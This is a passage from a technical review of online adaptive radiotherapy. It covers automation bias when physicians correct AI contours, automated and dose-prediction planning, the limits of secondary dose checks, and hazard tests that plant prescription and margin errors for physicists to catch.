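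*Adaptation Time as a Determinant of the Dosimetric Effectiveness* concludes that the time adaptation takes can profoundly reduce its benefit in about half of treatment courses for bladder cancer, when patients are treated with a full bladder and a dose aimed at only part of the bladder wall. For the prostate, which moves less, *Intrafraction Motion and Margin Assessment for Ethos Online Adaptive Radiotherapy Treatments* reports an average of 17.1 minutes between the two scans. Keeping 95% of the prostate inside the PTV in 90% of sessions required a 5 mm margin, or 3 mm if staff used the second scan to realign the patient.

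Some sessions also take much longer than average. In the Beijing cervical cancer study by Zhang and colleagues, the slowest session with edited contours took 28 minutes and 33 seconds to reach plan selection, compared with an average of 18 minutes for patients with a uterus. In Amsterdam, part of the uterus was outside the PTV after irradiation in 83 of 744 sessions (11.2%), even though therapists had checked it on the second image.

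Pancreatic cancer makes the trade-off harder. Rusu, Cunningham and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of intrafraction motion in pancreatic cancer treatments*, put a whole session on an MR-linac at 50 to 90 minutes, during which breathing and digestion keep moving the organs. The duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, curls around the pancreas and is hard to outline. In *Conditional organs-of-interest segmentation with plausible inter-fraction variation simulation*, two oncologists corrected a research model's contours for pancreatic treatment. Correcting the duodenum took an average of 198 seconds (standard deviation 176), out of an average of 354 seconds for all the organs.

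Conlin, Amjad and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Deep Learning Auto Segmentation Accuracy on Duodenal Dose-Volume Parameters*, asked how precise a contour of the duodenum needs to be. They assumed that contours become less reliable the longer staff spend perfecting them, because the anatomy moves, but they did not measure that movement. They used two research models to draw the duodenum on daily images from nine patients treated on an MR-linac, and compared the results with manual contours.

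Both models did poorly on overlap, with mean Dice coefficients of 0.73 and 0.57. Even so, the delivered plan's estimated dose to the duodenum did not differ significantly between the software and manual contours. For the weaker model, though, contour error correlated with dose error in the hottest 0.03 cm³ (coefficient 0.73). Conlin and colleagues suggest that highly precise editing may be unnecessary for dose goals for larger volumes, but that contour errors can matter where the dose falls steeply.

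This is useful guidance on where to spend review time, but nine patients are too few to show that the doses are equivalent. The test also used a finished plan, which probably understates the danger of a wrong contour.

### How much of an error survives correction

Guberina and colleagues tested what physicians do with a wrong target contour. The study, at University Hospital Essen in Germany, used pairs of scans from real Ethos sessions for bladder cancer. An oncologist had already approved the target contour on the first scan. Software transferred this contour to the second scan, taken after adaptation, and 13 physicians corrected it there with the first scan alongside.

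The team moved each contour in three ways. One method warped it using the bladder and rectum outlines, another used those outlines and the brightness of the image, and the third copied it without changing its shape. Each physician reviewed the same ten cases in three sessions, seeing each case once with each method. The order was random, and nobody knew which method had produced each contour. Because each physician corrected the same anatomy from different starting contours, a consistent difference in the results must come from the starting contour.

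The team looked only at small patches of the target's surface near landmarks such as the pubic bone or calcium deposits in the prostate, because there they could align the two scans locally and copy the approved contour across as the correct answer. They chose 13 patches where the two warping methods disagreed by more than 5 mm.

The 13 physicians and 13 patches gave 169 comparisons between the two warping methods. In 151 of them (89%), the contour that started further from the truth was still further away after correction. If the physicians had removed the effect of the starting contour, this would have happened about half the time. They made the larger adjustment to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but usually didn't move it far enough.

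On average, physicians left 70% of the starting error. The most effective physician left 43%, and the least effective left 103%, which means no net correction. Experience helped modestly. Physicians with more than two years of contouring left about 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than those with six months to two years, but those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

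The team also combined all 13 corrected versions into a consensus contour for each case. About 62% of the error remained, which was not significantly better than the individual average. Most physicians had corrected too little and erred in the same direction, and combining contours can't remove a shared error. A second reviewer who starts from the same software contour may therefore add less protection than a clinic expects.

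Suppose the software leaves out a strip of target 10 mm deep and the PTV margin is 5 mm. The study's percentages give these results:

| Who corrects the contour | Error left | Target outside the PTV | Largest starting error that would end up within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective physician | 4.3 mm | None | 11.6 mm |
| Consensus of all 13 | 6.2 mm | 1.2 mm | 8.1 mm |
| Average physician | 7.0 mm | 2.0 mm | 7.1 mm |
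| Least effective physician | 10.3 mm | 5.3 mm | 4.8 mm |

Individual corrections varied around these values with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If this variation follows a bell curve, an average physician would bring the 10 mm error within the margin about one time in six. This calculation leaves none of the margin for movement and set-up error.

Some dose reaches tissue outside the PTV, so Guberina and colleagues also estimated the dose to the pieces of target that the contours missed. They used the equivalent uniform dose, a single figure that gives most weight to the areas with the lowest dose, and counted anything below 95% as too low. There were only 13 missed pieces. With a 3 mm margin, five of them (38%) got too little dose before correction. After correction, using the consensus contours, the number was three (23%) with a 3 mm margin, two (15%) with 5 mm and one (8%) with 7 mm.

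The pieces were small, with a median of 1.4% of the CTV, which limits the harm in one session but also means that they might not show up in D98%. Guberina and colleagues conclude that the margin must allow for errors that reviewers leave uncorrected, and that these bladder targets needed 7 mm. Many clinics hope to use 5 mm or less with daily adaptation.

The study comes from one hospital, and the team picked patches where the warping methods disagreed badly, so it does not show how often such errors occur. It also does not test target contours that a neural network drew directly. Registration or plain copying transferred every target contour, although a network had outlined the bladder and rectum that guided the warping. Mistakes in targets drawn by a network may look different and be easier or harder to notice.

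The results from the rest of the contour suggest that patch selection is not the full explanation. Outside the patches, the two warping methods differed by a median of only 1.8 mm, and about 75% of that difference remained after the physicians edited both versions. The team had no true contour there, so this shows how much the starting contour influenced the edited one, not how large the error was.

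Guberina and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their data can't show how much time pressure affects corrections. The physicians had up to 100 minutes for ten cases, or ten minutes each for the target alone, with no patient waiting. The median target review in Berlin took three minutes. It is reasonable to expect worse corrections in a real session.

### Agreement without accuracy

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), a study from Birjand, Iran, tested a neural network's contours on planning scans, without the time limit that applies when a patient is waiting. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, contoured 15 patients by hand. Two months later, they corrected contours that an earlier version of Limbus Contour had produced for the same patients.

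The two agreed much more closely when they worked from the software's contours. The Dice coefficient between their CTVs rose from 0.78 to 0.89, and the 95th-percentile distance fell from 15.9 to 4.7 mm. To measure accuracy, the team added ten patients and had a panel of three experts draw a reference. The table gives the mean Dice coefficient with that reference.

| Structure | Software, unedited | First oncologist, by hand | First oncologist, edited | Second oncologist, by hand | Second oncologist, edited |
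|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTV | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Editing improved the software's CTV, but both oncologists had drawn more accurate CTVs by hand. The second oncologist's edited CTV, however, had a 95th-percentile distance from the reference of 11.8 mm, compared with 9.7 mm for the unedited software contour and 5.4 mm for the one drawn by hand. Using the software slightly improved contours of the bladder, which has a clear edge.

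When two reviewers edit the same software contour, their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls, so a clinic that monitors only agreement could mistake a loss of accuracy for progress. For example, suppose two oncologists draw one edge of a prostate by hand, one 3 mm too far out and the other 3 mm too far in, so they disagree by 6 mm. If they instead start from a software contour that is 10 mm too far in, and their corrections leave errors of 7 mm and 6 mm, they disagree by only 1 mm, but each is at least twice as far from the true edge as before.

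The same problem affects studies that build their reference from edited contours. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* (Casati, Piffer and colleagues, 2022), five oncologists in Florence contoured six patients by hand and then corrected automatic contours, which took 45% less time. The corrected contours were closer to their reference than the manual ones were to theirs. But the team made each reference by combining the contours it was judging, so the result shows that the oncologists agreed more when correcting automatic contours, but not whether they were right.

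The dose results from Birjand should be interpreted with similar care. When the team made a new plan for each set of contours, all the plans met the clinic's criteria, but a plan can meet them even when the contour is wrong. In a second test, the team kept the plan for the reference contour fixed and measured the dose it gave to the other contours. In one patient, the edited software contour appeared better covered than the manual one (65.1 Gy against 62.0 Gy to 95% of the PTV), although it matched the reference less well. The software had drawn the middle of the prostate too small, and a larger share of that smaller volume lay within the high-dose region.

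The study involved only two oncologists at one hospital, so the exact differences in accuracy are uncertain. The manual contours always came first, so other changes over the two months may explain part of those differences. Still, the study shows that experienced people can produce a worse target by correcting a contour than by drawing one.

### Bias or good judgement

Guberina and colleagues call their result automation bias. Arjmandi and colleagues offer both that reading and a more charitable one, that the oncologists may have seen the differences and decided they were too small to matter. On this view, a reviewer who leaves a 2 mm error inside a 7 mm margin is saving time sensibly, and calling that bias holds the reviewer to a stricter standard than any treatment needs.

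*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* describes a hospital where staff edited less after the first two months, until about 40% of contours went through unchanged. The staff said they had learned to make only the edits that could affect treatment. The paper contrasts this with an earlier audit by Nealon and colleagues that suggested automation bias among individual planning staff. In Florence, four of the oncologists judged manual and corrected contours without knowing which was which, and accepted both at similar rates. This is consistent with good judgement, but people may accept a contour they edited even if it is less accurate than one they would have drawn themselves.

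The two readings imply different patterns for large errors. Someone who deliberately tolerates small differences should correct an error properly once it is big enough to matter, while someone whose eye is drawn to the existing line should leave a similar share of the error whatever its size. The Essen results look more like the second pattern. The worse contour stayed worse in 88% of comparisons where the two methods differed by about 7 mm or less, and in 91% where they differed by more. The physicians had also been asked to match the anatomy of the first scan, and errors of that size can reach beyond a 5 mm margin.

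Neither study asked the physicians why they stopped, so some may have thought the result was good enough. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest interviewing reviewers after they contour, or tracking their decisions as they work. For healthy organs far from the target, reviewers who stop probably do consider the contour good enough most of the time. At the edge of a target with a small margin, their reason matters less, because a 7 mm error poses the same risk to the tumour's treatment whether the reviewer knowingly accepted it or never noticed it.

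Research outside radiotherapy suggests that judgement alone does not explain why reviewers accept software's output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. A wrong rating is too serious an error for a radiologist to sensibly let pass. Contouring differs from this task because a reviewer can fix part of an error, but in both settings experience reduced the software's influence without removing it.

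If reviewers do leave a fairly constant share of the error uncorrected, halving the software's error would also halve what remains after review. A better starting contour would then help more than having a second reviewer check a poor one. It may also be worth deleting a badly wrong stretch of contour and redrawing it from the image instead of adjusting the existing line. Guberina and colleagues did not test this, and redrawing could take too long because the bladder fills while the patient waits.

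## Testing automated planning and checking the day's plan

Once staff have approved the day's contours, the software makes a plan within minutes, and staff have a few more minutes to check it. Reviewers leave some contour errors in place, and the plan checks mostly can't catch them because nearly all of these checks use the contours without testing them. The checks are much better at catching calculation and transfer errors. The prescription, margins and dose goals are set before the first session, so the clinic has to find mistakes in them before treatment starts.

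### How the software makes a plan

An Ethos plan starts from a template, a reusable file with the prescription, the structures and dose goals in four priority groups. Each goal can also have a looser acceptable limit. Ray and colleagues give the example of a spinal canal goal of 30 Gy with an upper limit of 45 Gy. If goals for a target and an overlapping organ conflict, the optimiser trims the structure whose goal ranks lower. It also adds objectives, such as rings around the target that make the dose fall off quickly.

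The optimiser keeps lowering an organ's dose after meeting the goal, so two goals that set the same limit can produce different plans. For example, a clinic that wants less than 0.5 cm³ of the duodenum to receive 33 Gy or more can write the goal as D0.5cm³ < 33 Gy or V33Gy < 0.5 cm³. With the first, the optimiser lowers the dose to the hottest 0.5 cm³ as far as it can, so tumour next to the duodenum may get very little dose if the tumour's goals rank lower. With the second, it acts only on tissue receiving more than 33 Gy. A reviewer reading the goal list could easily miss the difference.

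On Ethos, staff can edit contours during a session, but they can't change the goals, the beam arrangement or the normalisation, which rescales the whole plan to meet a chosen dose requirement. Suppose 95% of the PTV gets at least 96% of the prescribed dose, but the template requires 100%. The software multiplies every dose by 1/0.96, so a rectal hot spot of 59 Gy becomes 61.5 Gy and exceeds a 60 Gy limit.

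Unity gives staff more ways to adapt a plan. Cui and colleagues list six, from recalculating the original beam shapes to making an entirely new plan. In five example cases they cite, the faster methods did not always meet the dose limits on the day's anatomy. A clinic therefore needs to test each method it intends to use.

### Planning from a predicted dose

Machine learning plays a small part in these daily plans. On Ethos, it is limited to the optional RapidPlan predictions, which the system recalculates for each day's anatomy. Recalculating them can help spare healthy tissue as a tumour shrinks.

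Other products rely more on machine learning, using a network trained on past plans to predict the dose throughout the image. An optimiser then looks for beam settings that reproduce that dose. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, Nemoto, Saito and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on 124 approved plans and converted its predictions into ring-shaped dose regions for a conventional planning system to follow. Dose prediction is also used in online treatment. The system in *An all‐in‐one workflow for emergency hippocampal‐avoidance whole‐brain radiotherapy in brain metastases* combines predicted doses with the original plan's goals to make each day's plan.

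Results so far are promising but usually include some human correction. *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* (van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of plans met every clinical goal when deep learning produced both the contours and the plan. Editing the target contours changed the plans, but editing the organ-at-risk contours did not. The workflow halved the staff's active time. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* reports that all 78 throat cancer plans were acceptable after planners refined them. With refinement, more patients had plans that met every goal, but predicted side effects fell only slightly on average.

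Cui and colleagues describe the test closest to adaptive treatment, which Domal and colleagues ran. Domal and colleagues replanned 23 adaptive fractions from 15 head and neck patients using predicted goals, and physicians who did not know which plan was which preferred the new plan for 19 of the fractions. This was a retrospective test at one hospital, so it doesn't show how the method performs while a patient is waiting.

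### The evidence behind Oncospace

Oncospace predicts how low each organ's dose can go, given the patient's anatomy, and sends the predictions to a planning system as goals. A planner still finishes the plan. The company built the prediction models from more than 5,000 past plans, nearly all from Johns Hopkins University. The FDA cleared the current version in April 2025 (K242748) by comparing it with the previous one. The company's 510(k) summary, which Innolitics republishes, describes two kinds of test.

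In the first trial, planners remade plans for 20 chest, 17 abdominal and 5 gynaecological patients from Johns Hopkins, using the predicted goals unchanged and without the usual trial and error. Mean organ doses were no worse than in the original plans, within margins of 2.2, 1.0 and 1.9 Gy respectively, and target coverage did not differ significantly. These results were far better than the trial required, since the company had chosen the number of patients to rule out an increase of 10 Gy, which would matter for many organs.

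The second test compared predicted doses with those in plans from other hospitals. For head and neck cancer, the average error was within 5% of the prescribed dose for 9 of 12 organs at one hospital and 10 of 12 at another. For prostate cancer, it was within 5% for 4 of 6 organs, and 5.1% and 15.9% for the other two. An error of 15.9% is 9.5 Gy on a 60 Gy prescription. The company attributes the differences to local habits in contouring and in balancing tumour coverage against organ dose. That is plausible, but a hospital buying the software may also have different habits. The summary lists no outside test of the chest, abdominal or gynaecological models.

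If the predicted organ dose is too high, the planner may stop before sparing the organ as much as possible. If it is too low, the optimiser may reduce tumour coverage to meet an unachievable goal. A clinic can check for both errors by running the software on its own past patients. Innolitics' *Oncospace* (2023) reports 77% fewer rounds of optimisation with the earlier version, tested on 32 plans, so the time saved may justify the effort.

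### Testing a planning tool before the first patient

Replanning past patients is the usual first test. *Assessing dosimetric benefit from daily online adaptive radiation therapy for esophageal cancer* reports that plans from an Ethos template were at least as good as the plans used for treatment. *Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* describes a similar comparison for ten head and neck patients. The automated plans lowered the average dose to most organs, including the pharynx, where the mean reduction was 2.0 Gy with a standard deviation of 7.1 Gy. With that mean and spread, the automated plan must have raised the pharynx dose for at least one of the ten patients. Even if no plan had failed in ten patients, a failure rate of up to 26% would still be plausible.

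Planners may judge an automated plan differently if they know where it came from. In *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy*, researchers gave plans random identifiers and assigned them for review to oncologists who had not drawn the targets in the manual workflow. The automated and manual workflows also used different contours, so comparing dose figures alone can mislead, because each plan tends to look best on the contours it was made for.

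Testing a template on past planning scans doesn't show how it will cope with changed anatomy. Ray and colleagues suggest taking a cone-beam image before treatment and using it for a full trial run on an emulator. Useful stress cases would include a much fuller bladder, bowel that has moved against the target, and a tumour that has shrunk. The clinic should run the template unchanged on each case, since staff won't be able to adjust it on the day. The clinic should also time the calculation. Ray and colleagues report 2 to 8 minutes for plans with fixed beam angles and 4 to 12 minutes for those in which the machine moves in an arc. Malygina and colleagues dropped arc plans for prostate patients because the plans took too long and improved the dose only slightly.

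A mistake in a template also carries over to every patient planned with it. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026) compiled 300 possible failures from 11 risk analyses. The high-risk ones included choosing the wrong template and normalising the plan incorrectly. It makes sense to restrict who can change a template and to repeat the stress cases after any change. Ray and colleagues recommend that a physicist with experience of adaptive sessions review the template and structures before planning starts, then the finished plan.

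### What plan review should catch

The AAPM set up Task Group 275 to recommend what a physicist should check in a plan or a patient's chart. *AAPM task group report 275.S* describes these reviews as barriers against poor or wrong treatments. According to *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*, the group's main report, published in 2020, drew on a survey with 1,526 respondents and an analysis of what could go wrong, and proposed 151 items for checking a new photon or electron plan. The items cover far more than the dose, and the most serious risks include wrong contours, unsuitable margins, unreported earlier radiotherapy, and a plan that doesn't match the physician's intention.

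*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* turns this advice into a minimum standard for clinics with different resources. For high-risk items, it recommends several layers of checking by different people. An online session leaves little time for that. The median plan review in Amsterdam took 3.7 minutes, which would allow about 1.5 seconds for each item on the full list. Clinics therefore have to check most items before the first session or leave them to software.

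*Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022) tested the TG 275 list of failure modes against practice at Northwell Health in New York. Ten physicists decided which of their own checks should catch each of 46 high-risk failures. A second group sorted 1,599 incidents reported over two years, 710 of them relevant to the initial plan check. The table shows how often the main check for an error caught it.

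| Error | Incidents | Main check | Caught by that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target dose | 83 | Daily contouring rounds | 73% |
| Dose in plan not as intended | 44 | Daily contouring rounds | 77% |
| Wrong beam settings | 32 | Physicist's initial plan check | 31% |
| Poor plan | 22 | Physicist's earlier plan review | 32% |
| Missing device, such as a layer placed on the skin | 21 | Physicist's initial plan check | 57% |
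| Wrong side of the body | 16 | Physicist's initial plan check | 88% |

In the contouring rounds, physicians, physicists and dosimetrists review prescriptions and contours before planning begins. The rounds covered 24 of the 46 failures at least in part. Therapists' checks before treatment caught many of the errors that the physicists missed.

These percentages cover only reported incidents. They omit errors that nobody noticed, so the checks may have performed worse than the table suggests. But staff probably corrected many contours at the rounds without reporting them, since inaccurate contours accounted for very few incidents.

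The results are discouraging for online treatment. Contouring rounds worked well because a group had time to review the contours before anyone made a plan, and there is no similar review for contours drawn while the patient is on the treatment couch. The Northwell physicists also found that they had no adequate safeguard for plan reviews by a physician who was rushed, or who was covering for a colleague and didn't know the case. Both can easily happen in a daily adaptive programme.

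### Checks during the session

The console lists the dose goals for the scheduled and adapted plans and marks those that each plan misses. This exposes a poor plan when the contours are right. If the target contour leaves out part of the tumour, the adapted plan can look better than the scheduled one because the software optimised it for that contour.

Independent software then recalculates the dose. *Commissioning and implementation of a pencil‐beam algorithm with a Lorentz correction* explains that this secondary calculation confirms that the beams give the dose the planning system expects, within a tolerance. Programs usually compare the two results with the gamma index. For each point in one dose distribution, they search the other for the closest match in position and dose:

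γ = minimum of √[(distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 3%)²]

A point passes if γ is 1 or less. Kalinauskaite and colleagues required at least 95% of points to pass at 3% and 2 mm, which *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* describes as a typical criterion.

If the comparison covers 3 litres of tissue, the 5% allowance lets 150 cm³ fail. A spherical PTV with a radius of 28 mm has a volume of only 92 cm³, so in principle the plan could pass even if every point in the PTV failed. It is therefore safer to also check the target's dose separately.

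The secondary software needs commissioning too. Brodmann and Baines (2026), in *Evaluation of ThinkQA (v2.0.1.11) as an online secondary dose check*, tested ThinkQA on 226 adapted Unity fractions as an alternative to a program that checked the dose at a single point. For Ethos, Varian supplies both the planning system and the secondary software, Mobius3D. Zhao, Baur and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning a secondary dose verification software*, studied how to adjust Mobius3D's model of the gaps between the metal leaves that shape the beam. Such adjustments should rely on measured doses, since tuning one program to match the other would hide an error in both.

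The check can also miss an error in an input it shares with the planning system. Balaji and colleagues note that on older Ethos systems, users can't inspect the registration behind the synthetic CT. On Unity, a density assigned wrongly at the planning stage carries through to every fraction, and a second program using the same density values would repeat the mistake.

*MRI-enhanced online adaptive radiotherapy by virtual integration of a standalone MRI simulator* describes a fuller set of checks for a workflow that combines a separate MRI scanner with a standard accelerator. Besides the secondary calculation, the team recalculates the plan as if the whole body were water. The team accepts a change of −1% to +4% in the target's mean dose, and a change outside this range suggests a fault in the synthetic CT.

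A script checks for plans that are hard to deliver accurately. A plan needs an extra measurement if its average leaf opening is under 8 mm, because narrow openings are more sensitive to small errors. A leaf that is 1 mm out of place changes an 8 mm opening by 12.5% but a 40 mm opening by only 2.5%. Software also checks the beam energy, treatment machine, normalisation and dose per fraction, and flags any target volume or total beam output that differs from the original plan by more than 20%.

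### Why staff can't measure the day's plan

In conventional treatment, staff can test a plan before the patient arrives by delivering it to a phantom, a block of tissue-like material with detectors, and comparing the measured dose with the calculated one. In online treatment, the plan is made while the patient is on the couch, where the phantom would have to go. Moving the patient to make room would disturb the anatomy the plan was made for.

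Clinics that go without phantom measurements lose less than it might seem. *Validation of a patient‐specific quality assurance tool for offline analysis* notes that these measurements can't reveal changes in the patient's anatomy or errors during treatment, and that the gamma index can miss clinically important errors. The secondary calculation replaces part of the measurement, but it can't show whether the machine delivers what the plan specifies, so clinics need to test the machine separately.

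In *Development of a phantom‐based end‐to‐end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy*, Niedling, Schindhelm and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process on Ethos 2.0. They put a 3D-printed pelvis in a phantom, took the daily image and made an adapted plan. They then swapped the pelvis for a detector and delivered the plan. The doses measured in six repetitions agreed well with the calculated dose. When the team introduced faults, the test detected 3 mm shifts, 3% changes in beam output and the wrong imaging preset, but not 1% changes in output or 1° changes in angle.

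The test doesn't cover automatic contouring. Ethos could not reliably contour the printed pelvis, so staff drew the organs by hand. A phantom test can therefore pass even if the contouring software fails on real patients.

Machine records allow another check after treatment. In *Retrospective log‐based quality assurance of real‐time MLC adaptation*, Crowe and Kairn reviewed 1,566 deliveries on a machine that moves its collimator leaves to follow the tumour. They found a rare error, which the manufacturer then patched worldwide. Such a review comes too late to change that day's dose, but it can protect later patients.

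Guidance on combining these checks is still incomplete. Niedling and colleagues report that *Quality and Safety Considerations for Adaptive Radiation Therapy* (2024), a white paper from the American radiation oncology society ASTRO, acknowledges that clinics can't measure every adapted plan and recommends that they test the full process from imaging to delivery, ideally with independent measurements. AAPM's *Task Group No. 395* (2026), which is preparing guidelines for CT-guided online treatment, was still meeting in July. In 2025, Shepherd and colleagues identified the need for best-practice guidelines for Australia and New Zealand.

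### The right dose to the wrong target

A secondary calculation can't detect a wrong target contour because the contour is not one of its inputs. Let C be the contours, ρ the tissue densities and b the beam settings. The optimiser uses the contours to choose the beams:

b = optimise(C, ρ, goals)

The check then asks whether two programs calculate the same dose from those beams:

D₁(b, ρ) ≈ D₂(b, ρ)

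The contour, C, does not appear in the second line. If it is wrong, the optimiser chooses the wrong beams, and both programs correctly calculate the dose those beams will deliver.

In the earlier example, the contour of a spherical tumour with a 30 mm radius misses a 10 mm cap. On that side, the contour ends 20 mm from the tumour's centre and the PTV ends at 25 mm. Suppose the plan gives 3.10 Gy inside the PTV and the dose falls by 6% of that per millimetre outside it.

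| Distance from centre | Actual tissue | How the plan treats it | Planning system | Secondary calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | Tumour | Target | 3.10 Gy | 3.12 Gy |
| 27 mm | Tumour | Outside the PTV | 2.73 Gy | 2.75 Gy |
| 30 mm | Edge of tumour | Outside the PTV | 2.17 Gy | 2.15 Gy |

The plan passes because the two programs agree to within 1% of the prescribed dose at every point, even though the edge of the tumour gets only 70% of its dose.

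A plan can fit the software's contours but underdose the real target, as bladder cancer treatments in Amsterdam show. Azzarouali, Goudschaal and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing human interference in an online fully automated daily adaptive radiotherapy workflow*, reran 340 Ethos sessions from 17 patients without editing any contours. They then measured the new plans on the contours that staff had corrected during treatment. The clinic required at least 98% of the boost target to receive 95% of the prescribed dose, and the plans met this in only 65% of sessions. The median loss of coverage was only 0.42 percentage points, but coverage fell to about 70% in the worst sessions. A secondary calculation would not have given staff a reason to reject these plans.

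Volume comparisons might have flagged many of them. Half of the unedited boost contours had no more than 78% of the corrected volume. If the true boost volume had changed little since planning, the 20% limit in the MRI-enhanced workflow would have flagged at least half of the sessions. Comparing bladder volumes could also help, because the boost missed its coverage goal in 17% of sessions when the bladder was within 50 cm³ of its planning volume and in 54% when the difference exceeded 150 cm³. Both comparisons take seconds, though neither would detect a contour of the right size in the wrong place.

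### Which check can catch which fault

The table assumes that each check works as intended.

| Fault | Dose goals on the console | Secondary dose calculation | Best chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target contour | No, the plan can meet its goals on the wrong contour | No | Contour review, with a volume comparison as a warning |
| Wrong margin | No, the PTV already includes the mistake | No | Review of the template and original plan |
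| Wrong prescription | Usually not, if the goals match the wrong prescription | No, it confirms the wrong dose | Comparison with the physician's written intention |
| Dose calculation error | No | Yes, unless both programs share the faulty input | Secondary calculation, plus a water recalculation for density errors |
| Transfer error | No, the console shows the plan before transfer | Only if it reads the plan that the machine received | Automatic comparison of the approved and received plans, then machine records |

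Margin and prescription errors repeat at every session, and comparing the day's plan with the original won't reveal them because the original contains the same mistake. Someone should therefore check the original plan against a separate source, such as the clinic's protocol or the physician's own prescription, before the first fraction. Researchers have planted such errors to test how often reviewers notice them.

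## Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors

A clinic can measure how often its reviewers miss a wrong margin or prescription by planting some wrong ones and counting how many they catch. Incident records can't provide this figure because they omit errors that nobody noticed. The few published experiments of this kind, known as hazard tests, are small and come mostly from one group in Houston. In these tests, physicists caught most wrong prescriptions, but some never checked the margins, and the rest raised so many false alarms about them that their warnings would be of little use in a clinic.

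### Choosing which errors to plant

Far more can go wrong than a test can include, so teams usually start from a failure ranking (formally, a failure mode and effects analysis). They map the workflow, list the possible failures at each step, and score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and detectability. A high detectability score, confusingly, means that a failure is hard to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number:

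risk = severity × occurrence × detectability

Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, scored 113 causes of failure in the Houston group's planning software. The highest score was 504 (9 × 7 × 8), for software that misplaces the isocentre (the point the beams are aimed at) because it confuses markers on the patient's skin with other objects. A physician approving a plan without a thorough review scored 300 (10 × 3 × 10). The team designed extra checks that lowered many of the scores, but the score for inadequate physician review stayed at 300.

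Ranking errors by multiplying their scores can place a frequent minor error above a rare dangerous one. In the same ranking, a badly placed dose calculation point with a severity of 4 scored 240 (4 × 10 × 6), while an isocentre error with a severity of 9 scored 216 (9 × 3 × 8). *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* describes how, because of this problem, nine physicists in Ontario compared the usual method with one from the car industry that gives severity more weight.

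Rankings also depend on who makes them. Jonathan Lucas and colleagues, in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), had two experienced centres independently assess their AI contouring software. One listed 11 risks and the other 18, with only five in common. Rankings change with experience too. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis for artificial-intelligence driven cone beam computed tomography-based online adaptive radiotherapy* reports that a team in Würzburg ranked its risks again after a year of using Ethos. The team found that steps added to reduce earlier risks had created the second and sixth highest risks on the new list.

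Detectability is probably the least reliable of the three scores, because teams mostly guess it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) chose ranked errors that had happened before, would at least distort the dose, and could be simulated. On the form that specifies the treatment, a wrong choice of lymph nodes scored 2 for detectability and a wrong prescription scored 3, so both should have been easy to spot. All four trainee oncologists who reviewed the form caught the wrong prescription, but two missed the wrong nodes.

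### The software in the tests

The MD Anderson group in Houston developed the Radiation Planning Assistant for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. Users upload a planning CT and fill in a service request, which includes the prescription and the areas to treat. Once a physician approves the request, the software draws the contours and makes a plan. According to the FDA (2023) summary, staff must import the results into their own planning system to review them, edit them and calculate the final dose. The clearance covers cancers of the head and neck, cervix and breast, as well as brain metastases.

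Unlike an online adaptive system, the Radiation Planning Assistant works from a planning scan before treatment starts, and nobody has to review its output while a patient waits. The tests are therefore most relevant to checking templates and original plans, which adaptive clinics also do before the first session, and are weaker evidence about daily contour review.

### Twenty prostate plans

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a prototype for prostate cancer, which the 2023 clearance does not cover. They made plans for ten typical patients and ten with difficult anatomy, and entered wrong values for five of the 20. Two plans had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy. Four had a uniform 3 mm margin, although the protocol required 4 mm behind the prostate, 6 mm on its other sides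 and 5 mm around lymph nodes. One plan had both errors.

The reviewers were five MD Anderson physicists with three months to ten years of experience. They had the protocol, but not the service request or the user guide, because Court and colleagues assumed that many reviewers never look at those. The instructions did not reveal that the test was about margins.

The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. Court and colleagues report a detection rate of 80%, but their counts aren't fully consistent. Four of the five physicists caught the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three caught those in the second ten. The list of planted errors has only one wrong prescription in the second ten, which would make the total 7 detections out of 10 (70%). The text gives two, which would make it between 10 and 12 out of 15 (67% to 80%).

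Two physicists made no comments on margins, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged many of the 16 plans with correct margins. Specificity is the share of those 16 plans that a reviewer left unflagged. The last column shows the probability of catching all four errors by flagging the same number of plans at random.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged | Specificity | Chance of catching all four at random |
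|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% | 63% |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% | 28% |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% | 4% |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | None | – | – |

Only physicist C's result is hard to explain by chance. Physicist A caught all four errors but flagged 18 of the 20 plans, so catching them is little evidence of skill.

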